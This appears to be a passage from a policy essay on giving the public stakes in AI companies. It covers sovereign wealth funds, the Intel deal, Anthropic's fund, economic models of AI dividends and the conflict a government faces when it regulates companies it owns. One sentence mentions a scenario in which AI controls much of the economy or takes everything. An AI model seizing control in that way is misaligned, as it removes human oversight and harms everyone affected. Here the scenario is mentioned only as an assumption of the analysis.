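Alaska's fund was worth roughly $80 billion in 2025, or over $100,000 for each of about 740,000 Alaskans. Norway's oil fund, which began in 1990, now holds more than $390,000 per citizen, by Zuckerman's figures. Both places had small populations and decades of oil money, whereas a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $183 per American.

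Alaska also had a clear legal claim to its oil royalties, because the state owned the land and the oil under it. The US government doesn't own OpenAI's models or the texts in their training data. Sanders tries to establish a similar public claim with his argument about creators, but that claim is moral, and Congress would have to make it law.

Politicians can cut even a well-established dividend. In 2016 Alaska's governor halved the annual payment to residents to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve the money annually. If an AI fund's payments also needed annual approval, they could be cut just when a recession or mass unemployment reduced government revenue.

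Economists on the left and right also object, Zuckerman reports, that Norway invested a surplus, while the US runs a deficit and would have to borrow to buy shares. The objection is weaker if companies donate the shares. But a government that keeps donated shares instead of selling them to repay debt is still, in effect, investing with borrowed money, and taxpayers gain only if the shares earn more than the interest on that debt.

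### Intel and Sarvam AI

The US government became one of Intel's largest shareholders in August 2025, when it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for almost 10% of the chipmaker. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) explains that $5.7 billion of this came from grants Intel had won but not yet received, and the rest from a secure chip program. Thubron's higher figure of $11.1 billion includes earlier grants. Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before the deal, so a company can be under considerable pressure when it agrees to share its equity.

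The government took no board seats and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. However, it received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories. The terms of a deal can therefore give even a passive shareholder influence over a company's direction. Citizens received no dividend, and any profit on the stake goes to the Treasury.

India may apply the same principle by taking a stake in Sarvam AI in return for public support. Kalash thinks the precedent matters more than the size of the stake, because it would let a state ask for part of the value it helps a company create. India's support gives it a better claim than the US would have on a company that received no comparable help. But the stake has been reported, not confirmed, and a small share of a start-up would bring 1.4 billion Indians almost nothing each.

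### Where the talks stand

By early December 2026, neither the White House nor any frontier laboratory had announced a transfer of shares. Trump had said in June that "pieces" of AI companies might go to the American public, and promised meetings with executives. In November he told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but did not want to be sued, and then told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

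The new Congress may slow any deal. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute. Tad DeHaven, an analyst there, says the administration acquired the stakes without congressional approval, and he expects the Democrats to investigate them in 2027. Some Democrats have already asked how the government keeps its holdings from influencing permits and other decisions, and who bears the loss if an investment fails.

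Anthropic was reportedly not part of the June talks about giving shares to the government. That month it published a plan for responding to rising unemployment. If unemployment reached an "unprecedented" level, the possible responses included basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing, according to Euronews (2026). US unemployment was 4.3% at the time.

In October Anthropic started a fund of its own. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and lets the board add 2% each time the company's value grows by 50%. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous step, a fivefold rise in value could bring the total to 11%. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and it may not use the shares for lobbying or political donations. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic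 commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that, with earlier pledges, about 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to the public good.

If Anthropic is valued at $1.3 trillion, the initial 5% of its shares would be worth $65 billion, slightly more than a 5% stake in OpenAI. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the public has no claim on it. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* points out that the company has not disclosed details of the fund's governance, who will qualify for payments or when they will begin.

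Two other offers are even less certain. Elon Musk said he would give one SpaceX share to every child in the US, and Trump wants companies to pay a local "dividend" for data centers, according to TVN24's *Trump chce, by firmy płaciły "dywidendę" za centra danych*. Trump did not say how the dividend would work. It would probably go to the towns that accept a data center, so people elsewhere who lose their jobs to the models trained there would get nothing.

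### When AI could pay for a large dividend

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to be before a government could use it to fund a large payment to everyone. His test case is $12,000 a year for each US adult, or about 11% of GDP. The required productivity, γ*, is a multiple of what automation achieved before AI:

γ* = [*b* / (Θ × (1 − *c*) × *m*)]^σ

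The variables, with his main values for the US, are:

- *b* is the cost of the payments as a share of GDP, 11%.
- Θ is public capture, the share of AI's capital income that the government really collects through taxes, fees or ownership. He uses 14.5%, the effective federal tax rate on companies.
- *c* is the share of that income used up by running AI safely and legally, 60%.
- *m* is the share of GDP that automated capital would earn if AI added nothing. It works out at about 14%, and depends on general productivity, the amount of capital and the share of tasks that machines can do, which he sets at 42%.
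- σ measures how easily automated work can replace other work. At 0.66, the two are poor substitutes, so human work remains a bottleneck.

With these values, γ* is about 5.6. It falls to 3.2 if the government captures 33% instead of 14.5%, and to about 1.6 under full nationalization (100% capture). On average, each percentage point of capture between 14.5% and 33% therefore lowers γ* about five times as much as each point above 33%. Nayebi concludes that moving from low to moderate capture achieves more than going on to full nationalization.

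That conclusion depends on how one measures progress. In percentage terms, the first step lowers γ* by 42% and the second by 52%. Revenue from a given amount of AI income is also proportional to capture, so full nationalization would raise three times as much as 33% capture if the companies performed equally well. Nayebi's result is about how soon a fixed payment becomes affordable, and he doesn't claim that 33% is the ideal level.

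The figure of 5.6 also requires capital to earn more than the whole economy produces, which is impossible. With 14.5% capture and 60% costs, the government keeps 5.8% of AI's capital income (0.145 × 0.4), so raising 11% of GDP would take capital income of 190% of GDP. At that cost level, no AI could fund the payment unless the government captured at least 27.5%. At 33%, capital would have to earn 83% of GDP, which is possible but extreme. In Nayebi's equations, a higher γ also raises capital's share of income but lowers total output from the same labor and machines, which is strange for a measure of productivity.

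His exact multiples therefore deserve little weight, but the accounting still supports his broader point that a government that collects very little of AI's income cannot share much of it, however capable the models become. Added to a 14.5% tax on the same profits, a 5% stake would raise the government's share of them to only about 19%. Reaching 33% would take a stake of about 22%, and Sanders's 50% stake would bring the total to about 57%. These figures assume that all of AI's profits arise in the companies that hand over shares.

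Other assumptions could move the result in either direction. Nayebi keeps the share of automated tasks fixed and assumes AI creates no new jobs, so he is testing a difficult case rather than making a forecast. A smaller payment of 5% of GDP would need much less from AI. A levy that drove companies abroad would not raise Θ, because Θ includes only money the government collects.

Nayebi also finds that a concentrated AI industry makes the payment easier to fund, because large profits give the government more to collect. He doesn't recommend monopoly, which can trap customers and keep out rivals. But low prices conflict with high dividends. If competition drives OpenAI's profits to zero, a public stake in the company pays nothing, although its customers may have gained a great deal.

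### Which policies last as automation advances

Growiec and colleagues compare many more policies but don't predict amounts. In their model, production needs physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. They follow three stages of automation, in which AI is first only a tool, then does some essential tasks alone, and finally does all of them.

In the first two stages, AI's owners may earn a great deal for a while, and inequality rises. But people are still needed for some of the work, and as AI becomes abundant, their scarce labor earns high pay. Inequality eventually falls back toward its earlier level. In the third stage, people are no longer needed. AI software can run on any available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input, and nearly all income goes to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital.

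The paper then examines how each policy would affect inequality in the long run. Universal basic capital gives everyone shares or a right to part of the income from capital, while a basic income gives everyone the same regular payment. An equal payment leaves the gap between any two people unchanged, so in the paper's analysis a basic income affects inequality through the taxes that fund it.

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income | Main weakness |
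|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls | Fails if people can sell their shares to the rich |
| Basic income from a tax on capital or computing power | Unchanged | Falls | Owners may move capital abroad or hide its value |
| Basic income from selling permits to build chips and robots | Unchanged | Falls | Inspectors must monitor what companies build |
| Basic income from a tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Falls somewhat | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today |
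| Basic income from a tax on consumption | Unchanged | Falls somewhat | Misses resources that AI uses for anything other than human consumption |
| Basic income from a tax on AI use, such as tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged | AI software's share of income eventually shrinks |

These effects have the same direction at every stage of automation, but policies on capital matter most in the last stage, when most people no longer earn an income from wages. A token tax could work well early on, while AI software earns high profits, but become less effective later. Governments may therefore need to change taxes as automation advances. For example, a consumption tax could help during the transition because it discourages investment less than a tax on capital does.

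If the paper is right about the last stage, a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic could be the wrong thing to own, because the money would go to whoever owned the data centers and robots, which may be other companies. OpenAI's April proposal for a fund with varied investments handles this better than a gift of its own shares. But the paper mostly leaves out market power. If a few laboratories limited access to their best models, they might keep much of the profit that the paper assigns to hardware.

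The results also depend on AI remaining under human control and respecting human property. The paper describes one future in which AI itself controls a growing part of the economy, and another in which it takes everything and the policies become irrelevant. The analysis does not model in detail how investors would respond to each policy, and it assumes that inequality within each kind of property stays constant unless a policy changes it. The ranking of policies is therefore a reasonable guide to what a fund should own, but not to how large it should be.

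### When the regulator owns shares

The main objection to public stakes is that a government with shares in an AI company has a reason not to regulate it. DeHaven compares such a government to a referee who has money on one of the teams. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, noted the conflict as soon as the 5% idea became public. If a safety rule lowered a company's value by $100 billion, the government would lose $5 billion on a 5% stake and $50 billion on a 50% stake.

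The US government already has an interest in companies' profits because it taxes them, but corporate tax gives officials little reason to prefer one company to another. If a start-up took OpenAI's customers and earned the same profit, tax revenue would be unchanged, but a government stake in OpenAI would lose value. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would remove the reason to favor one of them, but officials would still have a reason to protect them all from newcomers and free open-weight models.

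Companies may offer the public shares to head off new rules. Suppose the owners of an AI company see a 10% chance that new rules will halve its value. Their expected loss is 5%, so giving away 5% of the company would cost them nothing on average if it removed the risk. Kalash likewise warns that a small public stake could serve as "political insurance". This is a good reason to ask what a company expects in return for shares, though it does not prove that Altman has this motive.

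The talks in June show how the conflict could arise. Officials were discussing shares with OpenAI in the same month that the Commerce Department forced OpenAI's rival Anthropic to switch off two models. No public evidence connects the talks to the order. But if the government had already owned part of OpenAI, it would have profited from any customers who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI, and Anthropic would have had one more reason to suspect the motive for the order.

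Non-voting shares prevent officials from using a stake to choose a company's managers or decide what its chatbot may say, but the government still loses money when the share price falls. The public also gives up voting rights, the one feature of ownership that could let it influence the pace of AI.

Kalash proposes that an independent fund hold the shares, rather than a ministry that regulates AI companies or buys from them. The fund's voting rights would be capped or suspended, and any board members would be independent people with a narrow financial duty. The companies would get no protection from competition law, liability or safety rules, and no promise of a bailout. The Intel deal did not meet the first condition, because the Commerce Department, which made the investment, also administers the export controls on chips.

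If a fund pays for public services, the government will want a high share price even if the fund is independent. If the fund pays households, voters will want one too. Few people would oppose a safety rule to protect $7 a year, but a family that relied on $10,000 a year might well oppose a six-month pause in AI development. Norway largely avoids this problem because its oil fund invests only abroad, in companies that Norwegian officials mostly do not regulate. An American AI fund could not do the same, because the leading AI companies are American.

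The conflict can be reduced but not removed. A fund that held a wide range of companies, had no votes and paid out by a fixed formula would be safest, because no single rule about AI would affect it much. An ordinary tax on profits would be nearly as safe and involve less favoritism. Sanders's 50% stake could raise far more money and give the public real influence, but it would give the government by far the strongest reason to keep the companies growing.

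### People outside the United States

None of the American plans described here would pay people outside the United States. Sanders's reasoning makes this hard to defend, because the creators whose work trained the models live all over the world. If 5% of OpenAI were divided among 8.2 billion people, each person's share would be worth about $7.60 at the company's November value and would pay about 30 cents a year. That would help a poor farmer more than an American, but it is too little to change either one's life.

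Rich countries can buy stakes in AI companies that poor countries can't afford. MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, took part in OpenAI's November share sale. By October, Japan's SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company. If OpenAI's value rises, these investors gain, while someone in Malawi who lost work to AI would have no claim on the profits.

Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can make a country look more equal. When AI's profits go to owners abroad, the country's own rich receive less, so the gap between its rich and poor may narrow. But the country as a whole is poorer than if the profits had stayed.

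A country that imports AI can still tax payments to foreign suppliers. If Nigerian businesses paid foreign AI companies $1 billion a year, a 10% tax would raise $100 million, about 42 cents for each Nigerian. The suppliers might add the tax to their prices, and Nigeria would need enough skilled tax officials to trace the payments. Nayebi thinks such taxes could be combined with treaties on how countries divide AI profits, or with internationally controlled funds. He argues that the US share should be counted only after other countries' legitimate claims have been met, a condition that no American proposal yet includes.
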